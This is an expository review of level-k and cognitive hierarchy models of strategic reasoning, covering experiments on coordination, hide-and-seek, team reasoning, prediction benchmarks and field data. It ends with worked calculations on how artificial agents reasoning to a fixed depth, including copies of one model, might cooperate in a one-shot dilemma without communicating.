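Crawford and colleagues apply the same reasoning to bank runs, using an example from the economist Lawrence Summers. Each investor has $10 in a fund. Those who stay earn $1 if the fund survives and lose their $10 if it fails, while those who withdraw break even. In one case the fund fails if anyone withdraws, and in the other it survives if at least two thirds of the investors stay. Summers thought that investors would be much more likely to stay in the second case, and Crawford and colleagues agree. A uniform anchor, which makes each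 investor equally likely to stay or withdraw, doesn't capture this difference. Staying is worthwhile only if the fund is more than 91% likely to survive. Even in the second case, an investor who stays in a fund with 30 investors needs at least 19 of the other 29 to stay, and under the uniform anchor the chance of that is only 7%. Level 1 therefore withdraws in both cases, and so do all higher levels.

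The 7% chance of survival depends on the assumption that the others decide independently. An investor who thinks they will all do the same thing, because they all read the same news, puts the chance at 50%. That is still too low to justify staying with $10 at stake. But if a failed fund cost each investor only 50 cents, staying would be worthwhile at any chance above a third, so this investor would stay and one who assumed independence would leave. A modeller therefore has to specify how the choices of unthinking players are related, as well as how each player chooses.

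### Matching labels

Game theory usually ignores the names of the options because they don't affect the payoffs. Outside the laboratory, however, most options have names. Wolff (2021) gives the example of a driver who chooses between the northern and the southern route, not between option *i* and option *j*. Two people trying to make the same choice can use such names to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1960 that people are good at this, and the options they converge on are called *focal points*.

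Level-k models offer a simple explanation of how players coordinate. Suppose two players win a prize if they pick the same one of four labels, and level 0 picks one label 28% of the time and each of the others 24% of the time. Level 1 does best by picking the favoured label, level 2 copies level 1, and so on. Any two players above level 0 therefore match every time, even if they reason to different depths. But if one player assumes that level 0 favours red and the other assumes that it favours the largest box, they fail to match however deeply they reason.

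Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that labels help players coordinate much less when their preferences differ even slightly. In unpaid pilot sessions in Chicago, pairs of people tried to match on either the Sears Tower, then world famous, or the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When matching on either building gave both players a payoff of 100, 90% chose the Sears Tower. In another version, one player got 101 instead of 100 for matching on the Sears Tower, and the other got 101 for matching on the AT&T Building. Only about 60% then chose the Sears Tower, and the chance that two players would match fell from 82% to 52%.

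The main experiment paid people for matching on the letters X and Y, of which X stood out more. Crawford and colleagues report these choices in their survey, and the matching rates follow from them:

| Payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Player 1 chooses X | Player 2 chooses X | Chance of matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| 5, 5.1 | 5.1, 5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
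| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Except in the first row, player 1 prefers to match on Y and player 2 on X. When the payoff difference was 0.1, most people in both roles chose the other player's favourite, so they failed to match more often than if they had tossed coins. With larger differences, most people chose their own favourite and again failed to match.

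Levels can produce both kinds of failure. Suppose level 0 picks its own favourite. Level 1 expects the other player to insist, and so yields. Level 2 expects the other player to yield, and so insists. Level 3 yields again, and the pattern continues without end. As in the market-entry game, players match only if one is at an odd level and the other at an even level, so two players at the same level, including two copies of one agent, always fail. (In the entry game, level 1 insisted and level 2 yielded, because that anchor tossed a coin. Changing the anchor reverses what every level does.)

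Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich propose a level-0 anchor that chooses its own favourite more often than the other option, but not always. This can reproduce the reversal without the odd assumption that people reason one step when the payoffs differ by 0.1 and two steps when they differ by 1. Suppose the anchor chooses its favourite 52% of the time. When the difference is 0.1, a level-1 player 1 expects 0.52 × 5 = 2.60 from X and 0.48 × 5.1 = 2.45 from Y, and so yields by choosing X. When the difference is 1, matching on Y pays 6, so Y is worth 0.48 × 6 = 2.88 and the same player insists on Y. However, level-1 players reverse their choice only if the anchor's probability is between 50.5% and 54.5%, and nobody measured that probability separately.

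### Hide and seek

Labels also affect games in which one player wants to match and the other doesn't. In the 1990s, Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller had people play hide-and-seek with four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A, A. One player hides a prize in a box and the other opens one box. In equilibrium, both choose each box 25% of the time. In the experiments, the most popular choice was the third box, the "central A", which hiders chose 37% of the time and seekers 46%. As a result, seekers won more often than in equilibrium.

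These results are puzzling, because a hider who is tempted by the central A should realise that a seeker will be too. Rubinstein and his coauthors concluded that the players weren't thinking strategically and were just avoiding the ends of the row. In 2007, Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri proposed that the players were reasoning in levels from an anchor that favours whatever stands out. The same anchor applies to hiders and seekers. It picks the two end boxes most often, then B, and the central A least often. The estimated shares at each level and the resulting choices are as follows, with ties split evenly:

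| Level | Share of players | Hider's choice | Seeker's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19% | Central A | Either end |
| 2 | 32% | B or central A | Central A |
| 3 | 24% | B or either end | B or central A |
| 4 | 25% | Either end | B or either end |

Level-1 hiders avoid the boxes that stand out, so they choose the central A, and level-2 seekers look for them there. Summed across levels, the model predicts that hiders choose the central A 19% + 16% = 35% of the time and seekers choose it 32% + 12% = 44% of the time, both close to the data. Equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium predict the same choices for both roles, so they can't explain why seekers choose the central A more often than hiders do.

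Two features of the model look less convincing. The average level is about one step higher than in most experiments. The anchor's ranking of the boxes by how much they stand out came from fitting the hide-and-seek data, and Crawford and colleagues admit that ranking the ends above the only B went against their intuition.

Crawford and Iriberri then tried the model on a card game in which each player chooses an ace, a two, a three or a joker. They assumed that the ace and the joker stand out, and kept the same share of players at each level as in the hide-and-seek games. The model explained early choices well, including players' tendency to choose the joker more often than in equilibrium.

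### One anchor for several games

Someone who picks a box without thinking about the other player shouldn't care whether the game rewards hiding, seeking or matching. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, used this idea to test level-k models without guessing what stands out. The experiment used 36 sets of four or eight boxes, shown in a row, with one odd one out in each set, such as the word "love" next to "hate", "detest" and "dislike". They assigned 200 people to hide-and-seek. Another 80 played both a coordination game, which two players win by choosing the same box, and a discoordination game, which they win by choosing different ones.

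The coordination games reveal the anchor. Every level copies the anchor's favourite there, so if people choose the odd box more often than any other, it must be the anchor's favourite. It was the most common choice in 35 of the 36 sets, and Hargreaves Heap and colleagues dropped the exception. (The odd box in that set was meant to be Kabul, but more people chose Venice.) With the anchor settled, level-k theory predicts who will choose the odd box in the other games:

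| Level | Discoordination | Hiding | Seeking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For example, a level-1 hider avoids the odd box because the anchor favours it, so a level-2 seeker doesn't look there. In each row, at least one of the three roles chooses the odd box. So if the mix of levels is the same in every role, the odd box accounts for at least a third of choices across the three roles, whatever that mix is.

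The results fell well short of this:

| Role | Odd box chosen, four boxes | Odd box chosen, eight boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Discoordination | 22.8% | 15.4% |
| Hiding | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Seeking | 27.5% | 25.3% |

The average over the last three roles is 21.8% with four boxes and 16.4% with eight. Some people may have failed to notice which box was odd, and the coordination games give a rough estimate of how many. Allowing for them lowers the predicted minimum to 31.0% with four boxes and 27.6% with eight, still far above the observed rates. The theory also predicts that players in each role will choose the odd box about as often with four boxes as with eight, but hiders and discoordinators chose it significantly less often with eight.

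The predicted minimum doesn't apply to the cognitive hierarchy model, but Hargreaves Heap and colleagues think that finding an anchor that works across games is just as hard with that model.

Hargreaves Heap and colleagues argue that Crawford and Iriberri's model fit so well because it could have fitted many other results too. The model treats the two end boxes alike, so there are three possible favourites for hiders, three for seekers, and two possibilities for which role has the stronger favourite, making 18 patterns in all. Crawford and Iriberri considered two anchors, one favouring B most and the other favouring the ends most, and regarded a hump-shaped distribution of levels as plausible. Under these assumptions, versions of the model together predict seven of the 18 patterns, or 39%. Fitting the observed pattern is therefore weak evidence that the model is right.

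In *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, Crawford (2018) replied that the test is too strict about the anchor, because a naive player can tell a game of matching from a game of hiding even without working out how others respond to incentives. Crawford also argues that people in pure coordination games often use *team reasoning* instead of reasoning in levels, which means they ask which rule would work best if everyone followed it. If so, the coordination games don't reveal the anchor. Crawford also objects that counting the 18 patterns treats them as equally likely, when the rival theories can't explain the observed pattern at all.

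The point about team reasoning is strong, because the whole test depends on inferring the anchor from the coordination games. The point about naive players creates a serious problem. If the anchor changes with the type of game, a modeller needs a theory of how it changes, and without one can choose a new anchor whenever the old one fails. Crawford and colleagues had themselves credited the model's success in the card game to an anchor that doesn't depend on strategy, and warned that a strategic anchor could seldom carry over from one game to another.

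### Measuring what stands out

Researchers can avoid the argument about coordination games by measuring directly which boxes stand out. Wolff (2017), in *Elicited Salience and Salience-Based Level-k*, used nine measures for the row A, B, A, A. In one, 405 people clicked on a box. In others, people guessed where those clicks had gone or rated how conspicuous each box was. The first A got 21% of the clicks, B got 38%, the central A got 35% and the last A got 6%. On all nine measures, B stood out most and the central A stood out more than the last A. Crawford and Iriberri's anchor instead ranks the ends first and the central A last.

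This greatly changes the predictions. In one of the patterns Wolff found, B stands out most, the last A stands out least, and the first and central A stand out equally. Given this pattern, level-1 hiders choose the last A and level-1 seekers choose B. Level-2 hiders choose any A, and level-2 seekers choose the last A. No player at any level has more reason to choose the central A than the first A, so no mixture of levels can make the central A the single most popular box.

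Wolff refitted the model to the original hide-and-seek data, using each of the measured patterns as the anchor. With Crawford and Iriberri's anchor, the typical error in the predicted share of choices for a box is 1.6 percentage points. With the best of the measured anchors, it is 8.3 points, not much better than the 9.8 points for the equilibrium prediction that every box is equally likely.

Crawford and colleagues had already questioned this kind of measurement, arguing that someone about to play a game knows it isn't a picking task and may not expect an opponent to behave like a person who clicks on a box for no reason. But B also stood out most when Wolff described the hiding game before asking for ratings. Those ratings still don't measure what players expect a naive opponent to do, so the objection has some force. However, the objection also leaves the fitted anchor without independent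 support.

In *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, Wolff takes up Crawford's suggestion that level-k models shouldn't apply to coordination games. Wolff found that the model can explain choices in hide-and-seek with a small change, which is to assume that when two boxes are equally good, players choose the one that stands out more. But neither version of the model could explain choices in a discoordination game, even when Wolff based each person's anchor on their own ratings.

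The preference for the central A is real. In a later experiment by Timo Heinrich and Wolff, 51% of seekers and 30% of hiders chose it. In the games of Hargreaves Heap and colleagues that most resembled the originals, seekers favoured the corresponding box but hiders didn't. Wolff concluded in 2017 that nobody had a satisfactory explanation. Crawford is right that the difference between hiders and seekers rules out theories that predict the same choices for both, but level-k with a measured anchor can't explain the difference well either.

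### Team reasoning

A player who uses team reasoning asks "What should we do?" instead of the best-response question, "What should I do, given what the other player will do?" They find the combination of choices that is best for the group and do their own part, so they don't need to predict the other player step by step. In the stag hunt, team reasoning leads both players to choose stag. When players have to match labels, it leads them to choose whichever label is unique, even if nobody would pick it for its own sake. For example, a single sad face among smiling ones often works well as a meeting point, even though people who are free to pick any face might be expected to prefer a smiling one.

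Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, compared team reasoning with level-k in games where the two often predict different choices. Sugden helped develop the theory of team reasoning and also worked on the 2014 test. In one of their 18 games, two players each choose one of three circles. If they choose the same circle, each gets the amount written on it, which is 10 for two of the circles and 9 for the third. Otherwise they get nothing.

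Players have no useful way to tell the two circles worth 10 apart, so if both aim for 10, they match only half the time and average 5. If both choose the circle worth 9, they are certain to get 9, so that is the team's best plan. A level-1 player, who assumes the other chooses at random, expects an average of 3.33 from a circle worth 10 and 3 from the circle worth 9, and so chooses a 10. Higher levels also choose a 10.

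Earlier results for games like this were mixed. Faillo and colleagues describe a study by Nicholas Bardsley and coauthors with four options worth 10 and one worth 9. Large majorities in Amsterdam chose the 9, but people in Nottingham chose all five options about equally often, which neither theory predicts. The Amsterdam players had also played coordination games in which one label was the odd one out, and this may have given them the idea of choosing the 9 for the same reason.

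Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich had also run games with three slices of a pie, two of one colour and one of another. Team reasoning predicts that players will choose the slice with the odd colour in all four of these games:

| Payoffs on the two matching slices | Payoffs on the odd slice | Chose the odd slice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 5 and 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 90% |
| 10, 5 and 5, 10 | 5, 5 | 83% |
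| 6, 5 and 5, 6 | 7, 5 | 29% |
| 6, 7 and 7, 6 | 7, 5 | 7% |

In the first two games, people accepted a slightly worse but equal deal that they could both find. The paper's level-k model can't explain this. In the last two games, the odd slice was still the surest way to coordinate, but it favoured one player, and most people didn't choose it.

Faillo and colleagues designed their 18 games to find out what makes the difference. Level-k and team reasoning make conflicting predictions in nine of them, and neither theory succeeded throughout. People were more likely to choose the team's best option if it paid the players more equally than the alternatives. They were less likely to choose it if both players would have earned more from meeting at either of the other options, as with the 9 among the 10s. Faillo and colleagues suggest that many people don't see that an unattractive option can be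 a good place to meet. In an experiment by van Elten and Penczynski, players wrote messages recommending a choice, and very few mentioned the difficulty of settling on one of two identical options.

Team reasoning also can't explain why coordination collapsed in the X and Y games. A difference of 0.1 is trivial compared with the 5 that both players lose by failing to match, so a team would keep choosing X. Level-k reasoning explains why people chose the other player's favourite instead. But in stag hunts, the evidence supports level-k reasoning less than Camerer and colleagues suggest. Faillo and colleagues cite an experiment by Bardsley and Aljaž Ule that supported team reasoning. It used similar games, in which reasoning from a random anchor leads players away from the outcome that is best for both.

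Both sides of the anchor dispute now accept that people use more than one kind of reasoning. Crawford wants a hybrid of levels and team reasoning, and Faillo and colleagues doubt that any single theory will explain coordination. The experiments support levels best where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and team reasoning best where they have the same interests or can find an equal split. But a hybrid can predict behavior in a new game only if it specifies in advance which kind of reasoning players will use, and equality of payoffs so far only partly predicts that.

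Team reasoning would also lead both players to give in the dilemma where each either takes 1 or gives the other 3. However, Smerilli has proposed that people reason as a team only when no individual gains by departing from the team's plan. That condition holds in all of Faillo and colleagues' games, where a player who departs from the plan gets nothing, but it fails in the dilemma, where a player always gains 1 by taking. So people's success at matching labels is little reason to expect them to give in the dilemma.

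## Predicting new games and behaviour outside the laboratory

A model may fit past choices closely only because the modeller set its parameters after seeing the data, as with the level-k model of hide-and-seek. It is harder to fix the parameters on one set of games and then predict what people do in others.

The two tests often rank models differently. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, found that a model had the same rank in both only 45% of the time. One version of quantal level-k came fifth on the games used to fit it and fourteenth on new ones. Researchers had seldom run the harder test, on new games. Among 1,805 citations of the papers that introduced the main models, Wright and Leyton-Brown found only three studies that compared the predictions of more than one of these models.

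### Ten experiments, 142 games

Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten published experiments, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They divided the games at random into ten parts, fitted each model to nine parts and predicted the choices in the tenth, until every part had served as the test. They repeated this procedure nine times with new divisions. The same person's choices could appear in both the fitting and test data, so this tests predictions about new games but not new people. They also left out Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, which provide some of the best evidence for levels, because games with hundreds of possible guesses took too much computing.

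In 82% of the games, somebody chose an action that no equilibrium allows, so equilibrium theory gives the data a probability of zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore assumed that players choose at random some of the time, and the model fit best when that share was well over half. It still predicted worse than every behavioural model in eight of the ten data sets. Even when they picked the equilibrium that best matched the test data, which no real forecaster could do, its predictions were significantly worse than those of quantal level-k in six of the ten.

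They scored each model by the probability it gave to the choices people actually made, divided by the probability that random guessing gives them. The results are enormous numbers, so the table shows them as powers of ten. The last column spreads each score over the roughly 1,386 choices in a test part:

| Model | Parameters | Score (power of ten) | Gain over guessing, per choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
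| Levels 0 and 1, logit errors | 2 | 87.4 | 16% |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy, no errors above level 0 | 1 | about 90 | 16% |
| Level-k beliefs, logit errors, Poisson levels | 2 | 106.9 | 19% |
| Original quantal level-k, levels 0 to 2 | 5 | 108.7 | 20% |
| Hierarchy beliefs, logit errors, Poisson levels | 2 | 110.5 | 20% |
| Most accurate variant, levels 0 to 3 | 7 | 113.5 | 21% |

Quantal level-k was the best of the established models, outperforming the plain hierarchy by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. This difference is statistically decisive, but the improvement in any one prediction is small. In a game with three actions, random guessing gives the chosen action a probability of 33%, the plain hierarchy about 39%, and quantal level-k about 40%.

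Plain level-k and plain cognitive hierarchy models predicted about equally well, so it made little difference whether a model assumed that players respond to one lower level or to all of them. Models with logit errors but no levels predicted better than models with levels but no logit errors on some data sets and worse on others, which suggests that levels and logit errors capture different aspects of behaviour.

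Oddly, the original quantal level-k model fitted best when level-2 players believed that level-1 players responded to payoffs only about a third as strongly as they really did. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that this belief approximated the effect of a hierarchy, since a player who expects to meet some level-0 opponents will also expect more randomness. When they built in hierarchy beliefs directly, they got better predictions with two parameters than the original model had with five. They recommend this simpler model, with τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20 when payoffs are in cents. At that λ, a player choosing between two actions picks the better one 88% of the time if it is worth 10 cents more, but only 55% of the time if it is worth one cent more.

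The comparison also shows that levels above 3 add little. In hierarchy models with logit errors and a separately estimated share of players at each level, the score rises from 87.4 with one level above 0 to 106.7 with two and 110.4 with three. Adding four more levels raises it only to 111.4.

### The dispute over tau

Camerer and colleagues called τ = 1.5 a "good omnibus guess", based on nearly 100 games. Later researchers often cited it as an established finding, but the estimates behind it vary widely. Across 24 samples of people playing guessing games, τ averaged 1.61, with a median of 1.30. The estimate was 0 for community college students playing in pairs, 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In the other types of game in the study, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.21.

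Camerer and colleagues also tested whether τ carries over to new data by estimating it on four data sets and predicting the fifth. The hierarchy's squared error was lower than equilibrium's in all five cases, though only barely in the market-entry games (0.0046 against 0.0049). They say the predictions were only a little less accurate than when they fitted τ to the data set itself. That description is generous, since the error more than doubled in two of the data sets and grew ninefold in the entry games.

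Players could still have earned more by using these predictions. Camerer and colleagues calculated how much players' earnings could have risen if they had known exactly how often the others chose each action. Best-responding to the cognitive hierarchy model's predictions would have captured between 17% and 71% of that gain, depending on the data set. Best-responding to equilibrium predictions would have captured at most 39%, and in one data set would have lost money.

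Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated a much lower τ. They treated all values from 0 to 10 as equally likely beforehand, and the pooled choices then gave a probability of more than 99% that τ lies between 0.70 and 0.76. Only one of the ten data sets, a small one from Stahl and Wilson, supported a value near 1.5. In the four games with more than five actions, the median estimate was even lower, at 0.22. This suggests that the overall estimate is not low merely because 108 of the games have just three actions per player, which might be too few to reveal higher levels.

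Much of the disagreement over τ comes from how the model handles mistakes. The plain hierarchy can account for them only through level 0, and τ = 0.73 puts 48% of people at that level. When Wright and Leyton-Brown allowed logit errors, their estimate rose to 1.12, about halfway to 1.5, and the share at level 0 fell to 33%. That is still a large share of people who don't think about the other players at all, and many level-k studies assume there are none.

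The estimate of τ also depends on which games are included. Camerer and colleagues left three of Stahl and Wilson's games out of their shared estimate for that data set. In those games, people often chose an equilibrium action that no level reaches, and including these games would have pushed τ to 0.

The narrow range of 0.70 to 0.76 for τ doesn't justify much confidence about a new game either. A year earlier, *Behavioral Game Theoretic Models* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2012) applied the same method to nine of the ten data sets, with an equal number of choices from each, and reported a range of 0.51 to 0.59, which doesn't overlap with the later one. Both ranges assume that a single τ applies to every game, so they measure how precisely the data determine an average, not how far the next game might be from it.

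### Better anchors

If a third of people are at level 0, a model must describe their behaviour realistically. Uniform random choice is unrealistic because even someone who ignores the other player will probably avoid an action that has a low payoff whatever the other player does.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, looked for simple rules that could supply a level-0 anchor for any game using only its payoffs. The rules they considered included choosing the action that could lead to one's own highest payoff, or to the highest total for both players. Their final rule was a weighted combination of four yes-or-no features of each action. It predicted play in new games much better than uniform choice did, and it improved every level-based model they tried, although they had selected the features using only one of those models. These rules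 don't use the actions' labels, so they can't resolve the disagreement about what stands out in hide-and-seek.

A richer anchor also makes level 0 harder to define. Choosing the action with the highest possible payoff seems to involve no strategic reasoning, but it is also the best response to a belief that the other player will make that payoff possible. If the anchor can be any function of the payoffs, it may already include the strategic reasoning that the model is supposed to add at level 1. Wright and Leyton-Brown address this by letting a level-0 player see only one number for each outcome, such as their own payoff or the sum of both players' payoffs. The player can't recover both payoffs from that number, so they can't work out what the other player would want.

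GameNet, a neural network that learns its own level-0 behaviour from data, was the most accurate predictor of one-off play. But D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, showed that GameNet's level 0 is capable of strategic reasoning, so its accuracy wasn't evidence that people reason in levels starting from a nonstrategic level 0. They then built a network that provably can't reason strategically. It predicted far worse than GameNet when neither had higher levels, but about equally well when both did. So predicting people's play does require some reasoning about the other player, and a few explicit levels are enough to provide it.

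### How close the models come to a neural network

People differ and no model can predict all of them, so a score of 40% per choice could be close to the best possible or far below it. Given enough data, neural networks can serve as a benchmark for the best possible score. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games, about 17 times as many games as in the Wright and Leyton-Brown pool. Each player had two actions and got no feedback between games.

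Their network takes a game's eight payoffs and predicts the share of people who will choose each action, with no built-in theory of how people think. Zhu and colleagues then measured how much of the network's improvement over random guessing each theory achieves on games held back from fitting. All the models below except Nash equilibrium include errors and an aversion to risk:

| Model | Share of the network's improvement |
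| --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, same noise in every game | 82% |
| Level 2, same noise in every game | 86% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, same noise in every game | 86% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, noise varies by game | 95% |
| Level 2, noise varies by game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3, mixture and noise vary by game | 97% |

In the last three models, separate neural networks use each game's payoffs to set its noise, which closes most of the gap. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well adds only one more percentage point.

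Quantal response equilibrium, which has no levels, does almost as well in Zhu and colleagues' full comparison, so the results don't establish that people reason two steps and differ only in how many mistakes they make. This is partly because many two-by-two games can't distinguish two steps of reasoning from twenty. If one of the two players has a dominant action, both play the equilibrium from level 2 up.

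Some of the noise may also reflect differences in how many steps people reason. One feature of a game that Zhu and colleagues linked to noisier play was the number of steps best responses take to settle down. If some people give up partway through a long chain of reasoning, their choices will appear as noise in a model that fixes everyone at level 2. Noise was also higher when one player could win much more than the other, and lower when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff.

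Zhu and colleagues tested the models on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. Level 2 with game-dependent noise explained 89% of the variation in choices between games. Quantal response equilibrium with game-dependent noise explained 88%, level 2 with fixed noise 81%, and Nash equilibrium 26%. People also took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that were difficult according to the noise pattern, though both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24). The predictions therefore hold for new people as well as new games, at least for small games with stakes of up to 50 cents.

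### A Swedish lottery

Theories of reasoning are hard to test with field data, which usually contain too little information about what players know and want. A 2007 Swedish lottery was an exception. Players picked a whole number from 1 to 99,999, and the winner was whoever picked the lowest number that nobody else chose. In *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011), Robert Östling and three coauthors analysed seven weeks of play, with about 54,000 entries a day.

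To find the equilibrium, let $x_k$ be the average number of people who pick the number $k$, and suppose that the total number of players varies randomly around its average. Picking $k$ wins if nobody else picks it, which has probability $e^{-x_k}$, and if no lower number has exactly one taker. Neighbouring numbers must offer the same chance of winning, which requires

$$e^{x_{k+1}} = e^{x_k} - x_k.$$

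With 54,000 players, about 11 people on average should pick 1, and more than 9 should still pick 4,000. The average should then fall sharply at around 5,500, with almost nobody choosing higher numbers. Probably no player worked this out before buying a ticket.

In the first week, players chose low and very high numbers too often, and those in between too rarely. A cognitive hierarchy with logit errors can produce this pattern. Level-0 players spread their choices over the whole range, which accounts for the very high numbers. Against them, the number 1 would win 58% of the time and 2 would win 40% of the time, so level-1 players mostly choose the lowest numbers. Over the seven weeks, choices moved surprisingly close to equilibrium.

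Many players, though, seem to have picked birth years and other favourite numbers, which a uniform anchor doesn't account for. The later change in choices could also have happened without deeper reasoning, because the winning numbers were public. Erik Mohlin, Östling and Joseph Wang have since explained the change as imitation, with players choosing numbers close to recent winning ones.

### Films that critics don't see

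Film distributors sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that moviegoers infer nothing from missing reviews, so they expect an unreviewed film to be average, at 50. Distributors then gain by hiding every film below 50. Moviegoers who realise this expect hidden films to average 25, so distributors gain by hiding only those below 25, and the next round of reasoning lowers the cutoff to 12.5. As in the guessing game with a multiplier of one half, the cutoff falls towards 0 with further rounds, until distributors hide only the very worst films.

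Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 films with wide US releases in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012). Films withheld from critics earned 20% to 30% more at the box office than similar films, and tended to disappoint audiences. In an earlier analysis of 856 films, they found no such gain in foreign markets or DVD sales, where reviews had usually appeared by the time people had to decide. They also fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to the data, and it did better than an equilibrium model. The fitted model implied that moviegoers reasoned about as deeply as people in experiments.

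The distributors' behaviour is harder to explain, because they hid only about 7% of the films in the earlier sample even though hiding was apparently profitable. They may have overestimated how much moviegoers infer from missing reviews, or they may have wanted to stay on good terms with critics.

Distributors also choose which films to withhold from critics, so the comparison is not an experiment. They may withhold the films whose audiences pay least attention to critics, and those films might have earned just as much with bad reviews. Researchers cannot tell from ticket sales whether a buyer never looked for reviews or looked, found none and drew no conclusion. Only the second kind of buyer has failed to think about the distributor's motives.

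## Finite-depth reasoning between agents that cannot communicate

The evidence so far is about people, but an engineer could also build level-k or cognitive hierarchy reasoning into artificial agents, giving each one a specific depth and anchor. The calculations below illustrate what happens when such agents can't communicate and try to coordinate by prediction alone. They are not published results. They start with the dilemma in which each player either takes 1 for itself or gives the other 3.

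### Why depth makes no difference in the dilemma

Taking always yields 1 more than giving, so every agent from level 1 up takes, even if the anchor always gives. A causal reasoner still takes if it believes it has peers who reason at its own level. In Koriyama and Ozkes's inclusive cognitive hierarchy, a player looks for a choice that is still best when its peers make it too. But the player treats its peers' choice as fixed while comparing actions, so it still takes.

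An evidential reasoner gives if $p - q > \tfrac{1}{3}$, where $p$ is the probability that the other agent gives if the reasoner gives, and $q$ is the probability that the other agent gives if the reasoner takes. If the two agents' choices match with probability $m$ whichever action the reasoner picks, then $p = m$ and $q = 1 - m$. Giving is then better when $2m - 1 > \tfrac{1}{3}$, or $m > \tfrac{2}{3}$.

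An evidential reasoner that thinks in levels never chooses to give. To make its choice, a level-3 agent first works out what a level-2 agent does. That calculation is shorter than its own, so it finishes before the level-3 agent chooses, and it shows that the other agent takes. Since the level-3 agent considers the other's choice settled, its own choice can't be evidence about it. So $p$ and $q$ are both 0, and taking is worth 1 while giving is worth 0.

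This is true even if the two agents are exact copies. Two copies at level 3 will certainly make the same choice, so $m$ is 1 and both would do better by giving. But each believes that the other is at level 2, so neither recognizes that their choices will match, which is the only fact that could justify giving.

### Letting in peers

Excluding peers is therefore an obstacle to acausal coordination, separate from the limit on depth. Camerer and colleagues defended this assumption with evidence that people are overconfident, but that is no reason to build it into an agent that may be one of thousands of copies. Many people don't seem to exclude peers either. After an experiment on jury voting, Koriyama and Ozkes asked participants whether others had reasoned as they did, and 96% answered at least "sometimes", though they weren't rewarded for answering carefully.

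Suppose an evidential agent at level *k* believes a share $s$ of the agents it might meet are peers and the rest are at lower levels. It is certain that peers will choose as it does, and it treats the choices of lower-level agents as fixed. If a fraction $r$ of the lower-level agents give, then giving is worth $3s + 3(1-s)r$ and taking is worth $1 + 3(1-s)r$. The lower-level term is the same in both, so giving is better when $s$ is above one third.

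The table uses the beliefs of the inclusive hierarchy with τ = 1.5. Payoffs are averages against the whole population, in which half of the level-0 agents give:

| Level | Actual share of agents | Believed share of peers | Choice | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.5% | 60% | Give | 1.34 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 31% | Take | 2.34 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 13% | Take | 2.34 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 5% | Take | 2.34 |

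Only level-1 agents give, and they gain almost nothing from it. Their average payoff is 1.339 when they all give and would be 1.335 if they all took. They overestimate the share of peers because they overlook everyone who reasons further. Nearly all the benefit of their giving goes to agents at other levels, who each earn one point more.

Level 2 is close to the threshold. A level-2 agent gives if τ² is greater than τ + 1, or τ is above 1.62, while a level-3 agent gives only if τ is above about 2.9. But for any τ, the believed share of peers shrinks towards zero as the level rises, so agents that reason deeply enough always take.

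These results depend heavily on the assumption that only peers' choices match. Let $c$ be the difference in how likely a lower-level agent is to give, depending on whether this agent gives or takes. The condition for giving becomes

$$s + (1-s)c > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A very weak link to level 1, with $c$ just over 0.03, would be enough to make level-2 agents give. Deeper agents would need a substantial link, with $c$ at 0.23 for level 3 and 0.30 for level 4.

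An agent shouldn't believe in such a link if it knows exactly how the lower levels reason, because it can calculate what they do. But it may be unsure what anchor they use or whether they reason evidentially, and if the same people built them all, its own inclinations are evidence about this. Meulemans and colleagues trace similarity between agents to a shared origin, such as the same base model, or to separate agents arriving at similar solutions to the same task. Neither source of similarity requires the agents to reason to the same depth. For example, two copies of one model that get different amounts of time to think may differ in little except depth. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an idealised agent which favours simple hypotheses will always expect some connection between its behaviour and its surroundings, because a world containing similar agents takes less information to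 describe. The proof doesn't show that the connection is strong enough to matter in any particular case.

Agents that reason to the same depth may also be less closely linked than the table assumes, because two developers could build level-1 agents that have nothing else in common. If some level-1 agents reason causally and always take, those that reason evidentially should give only if they make up more than 56% of all level-1 agents.

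*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) models similarity directly, without levels. In its *b-similarity equilibrium*, a player who considers switching to another strategy expects the other player to make the same switch with probability $b$ and otherwise to stay put. If both players in the dilemma are taking, switching to giving earns $3b$ on average instead of 1. If both are giving, switching to taking earns $4 - 3b$ on average instead of 3. Both comparisons favour giving when $b$ is above one third, the same threshold as for the share of peers. When $b$ is 0, the concept reduces to Nash equilibrium, and when $b$ is 1, players choose whatever is best for exact copies.

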